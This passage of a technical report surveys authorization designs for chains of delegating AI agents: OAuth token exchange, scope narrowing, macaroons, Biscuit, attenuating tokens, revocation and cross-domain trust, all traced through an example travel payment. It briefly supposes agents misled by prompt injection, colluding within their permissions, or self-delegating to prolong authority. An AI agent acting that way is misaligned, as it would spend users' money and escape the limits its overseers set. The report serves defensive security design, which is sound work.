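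Comparing names is not enough when a busy agent runs as many copies with separate identities. If the token is for `agent-q` and `agent-q-47` presents it, the server needs a reliable list of which copies belong to Q. Q could also ask the server for a new token for Ana with S as its audience, which would match S's actor token. Before issuing that token, the server has to check whether Q may pass Ana's authority to S.

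Neither check distinguishes between two jobs that pass through the same agent. Q legitimately holds one token for Ana and one for Ben, and its actor token matches both. If Q pays for Ben's flight with Ana's token, every comparison succeeds. This is the confused deputy problem again, and the bank can detect it only if the token also identifies the task.

### Why a server cannot compare scope strings

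A server that enforces narrowing needs a way to tell which of two scopes is narrower. An OAuth scope is a list of strings, and Jones and colleagues leave the meaning of each string to the documentation of the service that uses it.

Let m(s, r) be the set of actions that string s permits at service r. A token with strings S and services R as its audiences permits every action in m(s, r) for every s in S and r in R. If the new token only drops strings or services, so that S′ ⊆ S and R′ ⊆ R, it permits nothing new, provided that no string restricts another. The server can check these two subset relations without interpreting any string. In all other cases it needs m, which the token does not contain.

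A token exchange normally changes the audience, so these other cases are the usual ones. The audience of Ana's tokens changes from `agent-q` to `agent-r` to `bank-payments`. The string `flight_payment` stays the same, but that means the same permission only if all three services interpret the string the same way. The string `read`, for example, covers appointments at the calendar and salaries at the payroll service.

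The server also cannot tell whether one string is narrower than another. A person can guess that `flight_payment` is narrower than `travel_payment`, but the server can only tell that they differ. Firm A could write the limits into the strings and treat a longer string with the same beginning as narrower, but this rule works only for some strings. It correctly treats `pay:flight` as narrower than `pay`, but it also treats `pay:900` as narrower than `pay:90`, even though 900 is the higher limit, and it finds no relation between `pay:900` and `pay:1200`.

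The proposal *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires each scope to be a subset of the one before, and gives the example of narrowing `inventory:read` to `inventory:read:item:123`. Access to one item is less than access to the whole inventory, but the longer string is not a member of the earlier list, so a server that applies the subset test literally would reject the example.

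A list of strings also describes some combinations of permissions badly. According to Jones and colleagues, a request for several scopes at several services amounts to a request for each of those scopes at each of those services. If P asks for `read` and `pay` at both the calendar and the bank, it requests four permissions, including the right to read Ana's bank account. To get only the two it needs, `read` at the calendar and `pay` at the bank, P has to request two separate tokens.

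### Permissions in structured fields

An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9396, replaces or supplements the strings with structured data. A client sends a list called `authorization_details`, in which each entry has a type, and the type determines which other fields the entry may contain. R's permission might look like this:

```json
{ "type": "flight_payment",
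  "max_amount": 900,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "payees": ["airline-x"],
  "task": "ana-conference" }
```

If Q's permission allows 1,200 euros and lists two airlines, a server that supports this type can check field by field that R's permission is narrower. It confirms that R's limit of 900 euros is no more than 1,200, that the currency and task are the same, and that R's one airline is on Q's list. It can also refuse a request for 1,900 euros. If the server keeps every version, the auditor can find the step where the limit changed.

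RFC 9396 offers no general method for ordering two entries, because the meaning of the fields depends on the type. Whoever defines `flight_payment` has to decide, for example, whether an entry without `max_amount` allows any amount or none, whether an agent may add a field that the earlier permission did not contain, and how to compare amounts in different currencies. This is manageable for payments, which banks have long described in standard fields, but harder for an instruction such as "tidy up the customer records".

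Liu and colleagues also allow agents to put a whole policy in the token, for example in Rego, a programming language for access rules. A policy can express almost any condition, but comparing two policies is much harder than comparing two amounts. They acknowledge that the comparison may be computationally intractable for arbitrary policies. In that case, the receiving service may rely on the authorization server's signature as evidence that the server checked the narrowing.

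Their longest example illustrates the risk. One agent receives a policy that permits the actions `cart_op` and `inventory_op`, and passes on a policy that permits `inventory_check` for item 123. The second policy is obviously meant to be narrower, since checking stock is one kind of inventory operation. But neither policy defines `inventory_check` as part of `inventory_op`. A program that evaluates them literally would treat `inventory_check` as forbidden by the first policy and allowed by the second, so the second would appear to grant authority that the first did not.

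### A signed record for each hop

Liu and colleagues start from two of the gaps above: an `act` claim records no limits for the individual hops, and it contains no evidence from the agent that delegated. They add that the existing standards provide no way to pause a delegation and ask the user. Their remedy is a new claim, `delegation_chain`, which accompanies `act` and contains one record per delegation. For Q's delegation to R, the record would look roughly like this:

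```json
{ "delegator_id": "agent-q",
  "delegatee_id": "agent-r",
  "delegation_timestamp": 1791370800,
  "scope": "flight_payment",
  "operation_summary": "Pay airline-x for Ana's flight",
  "delegator_signature": "...",
  "as_signature": "..." }
```

The authorization server must sign every record, and a signature from the delegating agent is recommended. With both signatures, an attacker who controls the server cannot invent a delegation by Q, and Q's operators cannot easily deny a real one. A bare `act` claim offers neither protection. However, Q's signature proves only that somebody used Q's key. If a forged message persuades Q to engage the wrong payment agent, Q's signature on that delegation will still be valid.

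How much the auditor gains depends on which optional fields the agents fill in. The smallest record that Liu and colleagues allow has no scope, policy or agent's signature, so it adds little to the nested `act` claim beyond the time of each delegation and a short description. With the full record, the auditor could see that P passed on 1,200 euros and Q passed on 900, and could establish that R had no authority to pay 1,900.

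The main drawback is the size of the records, which Liu and colleagues estimate at 500 to 1,000 bytes each. A chain of five delegations therefore adds 2.5 to 5 kilobytes to a token that is sent with every request. Many web servers limit a request's headers to 8 kilobytes in total. The authorization server can instead keep the chain and put a reference in the token, but then each service has to fetch the chain before checking it. Liu and colleagues recommend a default limit of five delegations.

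Liu and colleagues also recommend that the server ask the user when an agent delegates to a new agent, when the operation is risky (such as a financial transaction), or when the delegation crosses into another trust domain. A standing authorization can remove the need to ask. Without one, Ana would get one request when P delegates to Q and another when Q delegates to R, possibly while she is on a plane. A better record of the chain can therefore add to the approval requests that cause consent fatigue.

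The text is a first version and has at least one clear error. It lists the records from latest to earliest. To check that the chain is unbroken, it requires the delegator in each record to match the delegatee in the record made just after it. If P delegates to Q and Q delegates to R, this rule compares P with R, so a service that followed it would reject a correct chain. The rule would work if it matched the delegatee in each record with the delegator in the record made just after it.

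### Proofs that build on one another

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the path from agent to agent. The authorization server gives each workflow an identifier at the start and copies it into every later token. An agent joins the chain only when it acts towards a further service, so R would not appear just for receiving a token from Q. R can also sign an optional acknowledgment that it accepted the job.

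The proposal offers two kinds of evidence. In the "declared" versions, the authorization server vouches for the chain, much as it does for nested `act` claims today, but under common rules for extending and preserving it. In the "verified" versions, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a value that summarises all the steps so far. In outline, the server computes this value as

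c₁ = H(s₁), and cₖ = H(cₖ₋₁, sₖ) for k > 1,

where sₖ is the signed proof for step k and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. If somebody later changes or removes Q's proof, the fingerprints from that step onwards no longer match. An auditor can detect this only if she can obtain the proofs, so someone has to store them for as long as disputes may arise.

For each kind of evidence, a token can disclose the complete chain, a selection that the authorization server makes for the recipient, or only the current actor. Travel company B may not want every airline to learn which payment agents it uses, and the last two options protect that information. But Prasad and colleagues warn that a token with only the current actor is insufficient wherever access depends on earlier actors. With full disclosure, the bank could refuse a payment because its path leads through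 Q, which RFC 8693 by itself doesn't allow.

The proposal is more complex than `delegation_chain`. In the verified versions, every agent needs a signing key and has to produce a proof at each step, and all parties have to encode the data identically because a difference of one character changes the fingerprint. The specification is more than a hundred pages long. The signed path shows that the job went from P to Q to R, but not how much was permitted at each step, so the limits have to come from scopes or structured permissions.

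### One token for the whole transaction

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) addresses a risk that arises after R's payment request reaches the bank. The request may pass through a dozen internal programs that check for fraud, convert currency and update accounts. An attacker who controls one of these programs might change the amount or invent a request from Ana.

A transaction token records the details of a request when the request enters the bank's systems. The program that receives R's request sends R's access token and the payment details to a token service. The service issues a signed token that states whom the request is for, its purpose and which details must stay the same, such as 880 euros to one airline. The bank's internal programs pass this token along, and each one checks it. If a program changed 880 euros to 1,900, the signature would no longer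 be valid. The token expires within minutes, which limits what a thief can do with it.

The token proves what the original request contained, but it does not record which programs handled the request. The token's contents stay the same from one program to the next, so the basic design also does not narrow authority along the way. In comments on an earlier version, Dmitry (2026) asked about restricting a token to particular target programs and about using it across trust domains. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an extension, would add one field for the agent that performs the action and another for the person or system that started it. For Ana's payment, these two fields alone would name R and Ana but not P or Q.

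### Branches and present status

All three designs are weaker when a chain divides. Suppose P asks one agent to find a flight and another to find a hotel, and both send their results to Q for a joint booking. Liu and colleagues cover only linear chains and leave cases where several paths meet at one agent to possible later extensions. Prasad and colleagues represent each branch in its own token, but leave out rules for merging branches and any way for one branch to discover the others. Several branches can share a transaction token, which lets an auditor group their calls together, but the token does not show which branch a call came from. To check whether the branches together have exceeded 1,500 euros, a bank still needs a running total outside the tokens.

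The proposals are also at very different stages. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless renewed. A working group can adopt a draft, revise it and pass it to the IETF's steering group for approval. Only the transaction tokens draft has come close to that last step.

| Proposal | Who signs | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delegation_chain`, by Liu and colleagues | Authorization server; optionally each delegating agent | 500 to 1,000 bytes per delegation | Individual draft of June 2026, first version, expires 8 December 2026 |
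| Actor chains, by Prasad and colleagues | Authorization server; in verified versions also each agent | Keys and stored proofs for every agent | Individual draft of June 2026, expires 17 December 2026 |
| Transaction tokens, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues | One token service per trust domain | A central service that every request depends on | Working group draft of July 2026; the group plans to submit it to the steering group in December 2026 |

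Other drafts overlap with these. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to write `act` claims in several kinds of token. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) adds a signed receipt for each hop, recording which server added that hop. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would let agents narrow tokens without contacting the authorization server. The number of competing drafts suggests that many engineers see the same gap but have not agreed on how to fill it. A developer who needs a common standard today has RFC 8693 and whatever policy her authorization server enforces.

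### Whether the sub-task matched what the user meant

Suppose that every agent signs, each delegation narrows the limits, and R pays 880 euros for a flight that lands after the conference has ended. From the tokens, the auditor can establish who delegated to whom, when and within which limits, but she cannot tell whether P misunderstood Ana, Q ignored a date that P had given it, or Ana never mentioned the date.

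Liu and colleagues come closest to recording this. In their longest example, the user sees the text "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart" and presses a button to confirm. The assistant then delegates inventory operations to another agent. The token records the on-screen text, the time of the click and the note "User said 'manage cart', delegated to inventory operations". Another field rates the distance between the two as "medium". An auditor can use this to see where somebody interpreted the user's words. The signature proves that the server issued the token with this note and rating, but not that the user would have agreed. The example also gives no method by which a server could arrive at "medium".

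To judge the interpretation herself, the auditor would need Ana's original sentence, the task P wrote for Q and the task Q wrote for R. Putting these into the token would disclose Ana's plans to every service along the way. Liu and colleagues therefore advise that the description of each operation contain only what an access decision requires, and no detailed account of the user's intent. The full instructions would then have to stay in the agents' own logs at firm A, company B and bank C, and the auditor would have to obtain them from all three. Even with the complete text, she may not be able to tell whether the interpretation was correct, because Ana's sentence was ambiguous.

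## What prototypes show about tokens an agent can narrow by itself

To pass on less authority than it holds, an agent using token exchange must ask the authorization server for a new token. Other token designs let the agent add the restriction itself, and later holders cannot remove it. Each narrowing step in the induction proof then depends on cryptography instead of on the policy that firm A's administrators wrote.

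### Macaroons

The best-known design of this kind is the macaroon, a token to which any holder can add restrictions. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues proposed it in *Macaroons* (2014) as an improvement on web cookies, the small tokens that a site uses to recognise a logged-in browser. They objected that cookies are easy to steal, carry broad authority and lack flexibility.

The design relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code. Nobody can work out the key from a code, or produce the code for a new message without the key.

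Suppose firm A's authorization server and bank C's payment service share a root key K. The server creates a macaroon whose identifier, id, stands for "travel payments for Ana". Its first signature is

s₀ = HMAC(K, id).

Whoever adds a restriction cᵢ uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

For Ana's trip, this happens three times:

1. The server adds c₁, "amount at most 1,500", computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁), and sends P the identifier, c₁ and s₁.
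2. P adds c₂, "amount at most 1,200", computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂), and sends Q the identifier, both restrictions and s₂.
3. Q adds c₃, "amount at most 900", computes s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃), and sends R the identifier, all three restrictions and s₃.

When R requests a payment, the bank starts from K, recomputes the signatures in order and compares the last one with s₃. It then tests the payment against all three restrictions.

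To pay 1,100 euros, R would have to delete c₃ and present s₂, which Q never sent it. R cannot compute s₂ from s₃, and computing it from the beginning requires K. Changing c₃ to "at most 1,900" fails too, because R would need s₂ as the key for the new signature. R can add a fourth restriction, "amount at most 5,000", but the bank requires the payment to satisfy all four, so the limit stays at 900 euros.

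With macaroons, the bank tests each restriction against one concrete payment. It doesn't have to determine whether one restriction is narrower than another, which a server can't do by comparing scope strings, because any payment that satisfies all four restrictions also satisfies the first three.

A macaroon does not record who added a restriction, because no agent signs with a key of its own. The auditor can see that a limit of 900 applied, but not that Q set it. P also still holds its broader macaroon. If P sends it to R by mistake, R can spend up to 1,500 euros and the bank will notice nothing unusual.

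### Biscuit and public keys

The bank needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone who has K can also create one. An airline and a hotel site would need K too if they were to accept Ana's macaroons. A thief who breaks into the hotel site could then issue himself a macaroon for payments at the bank.

Biscuit replaces the shared key with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can make. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes an early version that merged the signatures on all parts of the token into one. Nobody could remove a part and keep the merged signature valid. The maintainers later found this scheme complex to implement and laborious to audit, and proposed a simpler one in a text that RustRepo reproduces. In Ana's case it works like this:

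1. Firm A's server writes the first block of the token and generates a fresh pair of keys. It puts the fresh public key into the block, signs the block with its own root private key, and sends P the token together with the fresh private key.
2. P writes a second block with its restriction and the public key of another fresh pair. It signs this block with the private key it received, and sends Q the longer token with the new private key only.
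3. Q does the same for R.

The bank needs only firm A's public key to check the token. That key verifies the first block, and each block contains the public key that verifies the next. The bank also checks that the private key travelling with the token matches the public key in the last block. If R removes Q's block, the token ends with P's block, and R lacks the private key that matches it. A thief at the hotel site would find only public keys, which would let him check tokens but not make them.

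Clever Cloud also found macaroon restrictions awkward to use, because each one is a string of bytes, and developers have to invent its format and write the tests. Biscuit instead uses a form of Datalog, a language of facts and logical rules. Q's restriction could read `check if amount($a), $a <= 900`. The bank then has to supply the fact `amount`. If it calls that fact `price`, the check fails and the bank refuses the payment, which is safe but inconvenient.

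The documentation for Biscuit's Haskell library describes Biscuit as a bearer token. The fresh keys belong to no particular agent, so an auditor can't tell from them who narrowed what. The software is fairly mature. According to the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project, Biscuit has a specification, a reference implementation in Rust and versions in several other languages.

### Attenuating agent tokens

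*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, March 2026), an IETF draft, adds holder-side narrowing to OAuth and ties each token to a particular agent. Every token contains its holder's public key. To delegate to agent Q, agent P writes a new token containing Q's public key and a fingerprint of P's own token, and signs it with P's private key. For every tool call, the caller also signs a short statement naming the tool and its exact arguments. A thief who copies a token but not the holder's private key cannot sign that statement.

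The bank receives the whole chain and checks it using only the root issuer's public key. Each token may list only tools that its parent lists, must expire no later than its parent, and may lower but not raise the maximum depth of the chain. The fingerprint prevents an attacker from substituting a different parent token.

R's token states its complete permission instead of adding a restriction to earlier ones, so the bank has to compare it with Q's. Niyikiza defines 13 types of constraint and a comparison rule for each. Amounts are easy to compare. For text patterns and logical expressions, the bank accepts only a few forms that are certain to be narrower, so it refuses some others that are also narrower.

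One of the draft's examples shows why the rules are so cautious. Suppose the parent token requires `amount < 10000` and the child token contains

`(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000`.

The child's expression begins with the parent's condition, but it permits any amount below a million because `&&` (and) binds more tightly than `||` (or). Niyikiza prevents this by requiring brackets around every added clause.

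The rules also make it harder to add a restriction nobody planned for. Once a token constrains any argument of a tool, it must list every argument the call may contain, and later holders cannot add to the list. If firm A listed only the amount and the payee, Q cannot limit the travel date. Firm A would have had to list the date in advance and allow any value for it.

The auditor now gets a signature from an identifiable key at every step, but may not find Ana in the chain. Niyikiza deliberately leaves out the standard field for the user, because a delegating agent could write any name there. A token typically takes 1 to 4 kilobytes, so Ana's three would take 3 to 12. Chains often exceed the size limits on request headers, so Niyikiza advises sending them in the request body.

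A reference implementation exists. An automated search for violations of the narrowing rule found none in cases with up to eight constraints and eight values. Niyikiza calls the rule novel, says its formal verification is unfinished, and urges developers to be cautious with the hardest constraint types. The draft was due to expire on 17 September 2026 unless renewed.

### The Agent Identity Protocol and its tests

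*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) reports more measurements for its protocol, the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses "invocation-bound capability tokens". A single hop uses an ordinary signed token of 356 bytes, while longer chains use a Biscuit with a fixed structure. The first block identifies the party who started the chain and sets the permitted tools, a budget, a maximum depth and an expiry time. Each delegating agent adds a block that identifies itself and the recipient, narrows the permission and gives a reason for the delegation.

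When the work is finished, the last agent can add a completion block with the cost and a fingerprint of the result. R's block could record that the flight cost 880 euros. By default, the block is R's own report, but Q or an outside party can countersign it.

The budget sets a ceiling for each token, but the service that checks the token does not add up what the agent has already spent, so with a ceiling of 900 euros, R could pay 880 euros twice. Prakash leaves running totals to the software that runs the agents.

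Prakash implemented the protocol in 1,214 lines of Rust and 827 lines of Python, and confirmed that each version accepts and rejects the same tokens as the other. The benchmarks ran on one Apple M3 Max computer. For chained tokens, they gave these averages over 100 runs:

| Delegations | Size, Python | Size, Rust | Time to verify, Python | Time to verify, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 bytes | 520 bytes | 0.110 ms | 0.188 ms |
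| 3 | 1,512 bytes | 1,696 bytes | 0.315 ms | 0.516 ms |
| 5 | 2,196 bytes | 2,448 bytes | 0.447 ms | 0.745 ms |

Both size and time grow roughly in proportion to the number of delegations. A five-step chain is about as large as the lowest estimate Liu and colleagues give for their `delegation_chain` records.

Prakash then measured tool calls over HTTP with both programs on the same computer. A call took 0.301 milliseconds without authentication, 0.523 with a single-hop token and 0.481 with a chained one. In a further test, one agent delegated a task to another, and both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Over ten runs, the protocol took an average of 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or less than 0.1 percent.

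These results make it very likely that checking signatures takes almost no time compared with waiting for a language model. They provide little evidence about delays between organisations. For example, a service handling an issuer's token for the first time has to fetch the issuer's public key over the internet, and a test on one machine does not measure that delay.

The security test consisted of six kinds of attack, with 100 attempts each:

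| Attack | Agent Identity Protocol | Plain signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the permission | rejected | rejected |
| Delegating beyond the maximum depth | rejected | accepted |
| Presenting an expired token | rejected | rejected |
| Signing with the wrong key | rejected | rejected |
| Delegating without giving a reason | rejected | accepted |
| Altering the token | rejected | rejected |

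The protocol rejected all 600 attempts, plain signed tokens rejected 400, and a system without authentication rejected none. This is good evidence that the code enforces its own rules, but weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. Every attack broke a rule that the protocol checks, and repeating an attack a hundred times adds little because a program that follows fixed rules will usually give the same result each time. Plain tokens have no field for the depth limit or the stated reason, so they missed the two attacks involving those fields. An agent can also easily fake the stated reason, since writing "task" in the field passes the check.

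Prakash did not test the protocol with real users, under sustained load, between data centres or against a real OAuth 2.1 system. The protocol has no working revocation. Prakash acknowledges that it also doesn't stop an attacker from replaying a stolen token before it expires, or agents from colluding within their permissions. The tests did not include prompt injection either. An injected message that leads R to buy the wrong ticket from the right airline would pass every check in the table.

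Zhou and Zhang describe prototypes that put the controls elsewhere. CAPMAS uses macaroons, but has a program choose the initial permissions by comparing their meaning with the task. SAGA separates permission to contact an agent from authorization of each later request, so R could accept Q as a business partner and still refuse a particular payment. In SUDP, the user approves a precise description of an operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the matching operation. The agent has no reusable credential to leak, but approved operations cannot run while the custodian is offline.

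### Central servers or self-contained tokens

Prakash and Niyikiza both conclude that agents need tokens they can narrow themselves. In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, Kalyanasundaram (2026) argues for extending OAuth, OpenID Connect and SCIM (a standard for creating, suspending and deleting accounts). Kalyanasundaram considers token exchange exactly the right tool for narrowing authority along a chain, and would accept a new mechanism only where existing standards cannot meet a need. All three have an interest in the outcome: Prakash designed one of the new protocols, Niyikiza works at Tenuo and wrote the draft, and Kalyanasundaram works for WSO2, which sells identity software.

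Latency is a weaker argument for self-contained tokens than their supporters suggest. Niyikiza objects that token exchange needs a round trip to the authorization server at every hop, which is impractical when agents call tools in rapid succession. But the two-agent task Prakash measured took 2.75 seconds, so an exchange of 50 milliseconds (an assumed figure) would add less than 2 percent. The round trips matter more when one agent starts a thousand sub-agents, because the server then has to handle a thousand exchanges at once.

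Availability is a stronger argument for tokens an agent can narrow by itself. A server that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and agents that depend on it cannot delegate during that time. If a chain needs three such servers in different organisations, and they fail independently, at least one will be down for about 130 minutes a month. Agents with self-contained tokens can keep delegating through an outage until their tokens expire.

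A central server, on the other hand, lets firm A change its decisions in one place. The server can refuse a delegation to an agent that looked safe an hour earlier, and it can log every exchange. Kalyanasundaram adds that administrators can list all agents in a team and suspend any of them, and that permanently retiring an agent should also remove its sub-agents' identities and delegations. With self-contained tokens, by contrast, P can give Q authority without firm A learning that Q exists.

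Adoption also favours the central server. Prakash concedes that OAuth is the better choice within one domain because its software is mature and its security is well understood. Prakash argues against it for longer chains partly on the grounds that token exchange leaves no record of the earlier steps, but nested `act` claims can provide one. Niyikiza describes the weakness more accurately, saying that these claims are informational and that the bank cannot use them to verify for itself that authority narrowed. In slides on macaroons, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them and notes that the most common library is quirky and not widely liked.

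Madden also describes a compromise that puts macaroons inside OAuth. Q adds a restriction by itself, but the bank asks the authorization server to check the finished token. The server returns the permission that remains after all restrictions, including the earliest expiry time. The root key K never leaves the server, so the bank cannot forge tokens. The server can also refuse a token that Ana has revoked. Delegation needs no network connection, but the bank must contact the server each time it checks a token.

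South says the choice depends on architecture, and that token exchange suits centrally managed systems while self-contained tokens suit decentralised, changing networks of agents. For agents inside firm A, the case for the central server looks stronger, because the server already exists and self-contained tokens would save little time. The case for self-contained tokens is stronger when several organisations are involved. Even Kalyanasundaram recommends credentials that the receiver can check locally in that setting, and concedes that nobody has yet solved how to limit the total authority in a deep chain at scale.

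### How long authority outlives its withdrawal

If the bank checks tokens without contacting anyone, it does not know that Ana has withdrawn her permission until it receives a separate message. Without that message, a token keeps working until it expires. How long that takes depends on whether a new token inherits its parent's expiry time or gets its own.

If no token may expire later than its parent, every token in the chain expires by the time P's does. Let T be the longest lifetime of a single token. If Ana withdraws her permission just after firm A issues P's token, tokens in the chain can stay valid for at most T afterwards, however many agents take part. If she withdraws at time t after that token was issued, they can stay valid for at most T − t.

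Now suppose that each agent can give the next one a fresh lifetime of T. A chain of h tokens can last much longer if each agent delegates at the last moment. If every delegation happens a short time d before the delegating agent's token expires, the last token expires at

hT − (h − 1)d,

which approaches hT as d shrinks. With three tokens, one-hour lifetimes and delegation one minute before expiry, R could still pay 178 minutes after Ana's withdrawal.

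| Lifetime T | Tokens in the chain | Inherited expiry | Fresh lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 | 5 minutes | almost 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3 | 1 hour | almost 3 hours |
| 1 hour | 5 | 1 hour | almost 5 hours |
| 24 hours | 5 | 24 hours | almost 5 days |

The same agent can hold more than one of the h tokens. An attacker who controls Q could have it delegate to itself repeatedly. Without a depth limit, each new token's fresh lifetime would let the authority last indefinitely.

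Macaroons and Biscuits inherit the expiry automatically, since a later restriction cannot cancel an earlier one. Niyikiza and Prakash both require this explicitly. With token exchange, the server sets the lifetime. If the server checks before each exchange that Ana's permission still stands, it issues no tokens after she withdraws it, and the last token already issued expires within T. If the server skips that check and gives each new token a fresh lifetime, the exposure can approach hT.

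A small T is the obvious remedy, but the shorter the lifetime, the more the agents depend on the server again and the less they gain from delegating offline. Prakash recommends lifetimes of less than an hour. Niyikiza suggests an upper bound of 90 days and advises much shorter lifetimes in practice. P may have to wait 48 hours for a cheaper fare, which would require 48 one-hour tokens in a row from firm A, or 576 five-minute tokens. Child tokens expire with their parent, so if Q was working throughout, P would also have to give Q a new token each time.

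Revocation lists are an alternative. An early version of Biscuit's Haskell library lets a service look up each token's revocation identifier, but the service then needs a current list, which somebody has to maintain and distribute. Prakash's protocol has a place for the address of such a list, but neither implementation checks it.

### Limits on the number of uses

If R made one 900-euro payment every second, it could make 3,600 payments in an hour, worth 3.24 million euros. The bank's other controls would probably stop this, but R's token would not, because Niyikiza's constraints and Prakash's budgets both apply to each call separately. South's proposed cap on operations would limit the damage.

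Let r be the number of payments R can make per hour, a the largest amount per payment and N the permitted number of uses. Without a cap, the most R can spend is a × r × T. With a cap it is

a × min(N, rT).

For N = 3 and a = 900, the maximum is 2,700 euros, whether the token lasts for an hour or a week. The cap helps least when one use is enough to cause the damage, such as a query that copies an entire customer database.

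The bank needs only a clock to enforce an expiry time, but to enforce a cap on uses it has to record each use. A token looks the same the second time R presents it, and its signature is still valid. If the bank runs four servers that keep separate counts, R can use a token with N = 3 up to twelve times and spend 10,800 euros. The servers therefore need a shared counter, and each has to check and update it in one step so that two simultaneous requests cannot both take the last use. The bank could instead divide the uses among its servers in advance, but then one server may refuse a legitimate payment while another still has uses left.

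Niyikiza's draft has the same problem with replay. A signed statement for a tool call stays usable for about a minute, so a thief who intercepts it could submit it again. For irreversible actions such as payments and deletions, Niyikiza requires the receiving service to remember which statements it has accepted, but leaves the design of that memory to each deployment.

Branching chains are a problem for use limits as well as spending limits. If Q may make three payments and passes that limit to each of two payment agents, they can make six between them. Q could allow one agent two payments and the other agent one, but the bank could not verify this split from the tokens, because each chain shows only an agent's predecessors. Uses therefore have to be counted against the token that both branches descend from.

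For payments at bank C, the bank can keep this counter itself, and firm A's server need not be online. But if Ana allows three bookings in total across an airline, a hotel and a railway, all three companies have to consult the same counter and trust whoever runs it.

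## What the standards offer for trust between identity domains

Bank C can count R's payments by itself, but it cannot decide by itself whether to believe what firm A says about Ana. The token listings avoided this difficulty by making P, Q and R clients of one authorization server. In reality firm A, company B and bank C would each run their own. When P first contacts B, the company has to settle five matters:

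1. Whose signing keys it accepts. B needs a reason to believe that a given public key belongs to firm A.
2. Who "Ana" is in its own records. Firm A knows her as `ana@firm-a.example`. B may have her as customer 20417, as two different customers, or not at all.
3. What firm A's permissions mean at B. The label `flight_payment` may or may not include seat reservations and change fees.
4. Whether firm A may grant them. Firm A can let Ana spend its travel budget, but it has no right to let P charge her private card or use up her air miles.
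5. Who answers for harm. If R pays 1,900 euros, somebody has to bear the loss.

A valid signature settles none of these matters, so the organisations have to agree on them. The law gives them little help with liability. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources in *AI Identity* and found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. They note that the EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. If firm A and company B have a contract, they can still use it to divide losses.

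### Exchanging a token at the border

The IETF's general method for crossing from one domain to another is identity chaining. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine token exchange with an older OAuth standard that lets a client trade a signed statement for an access token. For Ana's trip, the sequence is:

1. P finds out which authorization server protects B's booking service, either from the service's published metadata or from a list that firm A keeps.
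2. P sends Ana's token to firm A's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to B's server.
3. Firm A's server checks its policy and returns the grant, a signed statement about Ana and the access she has allowed.
4. P presents the grant to B's authorization server.
5. B's server checks the signature with firm A's public key, finds Ana in its records and applies its own policy. If all is well, it issues an access token.
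6. P uses this token at the booking service.

The grant might contain:

```json
{ "iss": "https://as.firm-a.example",
  "sub": "ana@firm-a.example",
  "aud": "https://as.company-b.example",
  "scope": "flight_booking",
  "iat": 1791370800, "exp": 1791370860 }
```

The booking service still accepts only tokens from B's own server, so B handles foreign issuers in just one place. If the grant's `aud` field also named bank C, B could present the grant there and obtain a token for Ana's account, so Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend naming a single server.

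The method works only if B already trusts firm A's keys and accepts firm A's authority to issue grants. B can fetch the keys from an address that firm A publishes, which makes old keys easy to replace, but somebody at B still has to decide whether to accept firm A's grants. Either server may translate Ana's identifier into the one B uses, and B's server must refuse the request if it cannot identify her.

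The standards offer less help with what permissions mean. Schwenkschuster and colleagues say that both sides need to agree on the meaning of the claims, but they define no format for translated claims. Firm A's server should also verify that the requested scopes carry no more privilege than Ana's original token. That comparison is already hard with firm A's own labels, and it is harder with `flight_booking`, a label that firm B invented.

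The procedure repeats at the next domain boundary, where B's server writes a grant for bank C. Both servers may add, remove or change claims. If B's server turns a limit of 900 euros into 9,000 by mistake, the bank receives a valid signature on the wrong figure. DeCock (2026) writes in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* that the receiving domain learns who originally authorised the request and what that person was allowed to do, but bank C has to rely on B for this information. The bank could also ask for firm A's original statement, but then it would need a reason to trust firm A's keys, which the repeated exchange was supposed to make unnecessary.

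The grant is also a bearer credential, so Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest making it short-lived and single-use, and requiring P to authenticate to B's server. If B can't manage accounts for all of firm A's agents, firm A's server can collect the access token on P's behalf. B then authenticates only firm A's server, and can identify P only if the grant names it.

The IETF's steering group has approved the specification as a Proposed Standard, the first level of the standards track, and it is in the RFC Editor's queue awaiting publication. DeCock, who works for the identity software company Duende, says developers can already build the exchange with the company's extension points.

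### An identity provider that both services already use

Suppose firm A has a corporate account at company B, and A's employees log in to B's website with their work accounts. B already accepts A's keys and knows which customer record belongs to each employee. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) uses this existing login arrangement to give programs access. The pattern is also called Cross-App Access.

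1. Ana logs in to P through firm A's identity provider, the system that authenticates its employees. P receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. P sends this statement to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to B's authorization server. The provider checks whether firm A's policy lets P reach B on Ana's behalf.
3. P authenticates to B's server with its own credentials there, presents the grant, and receives an access token.
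4. P calls the booking service.

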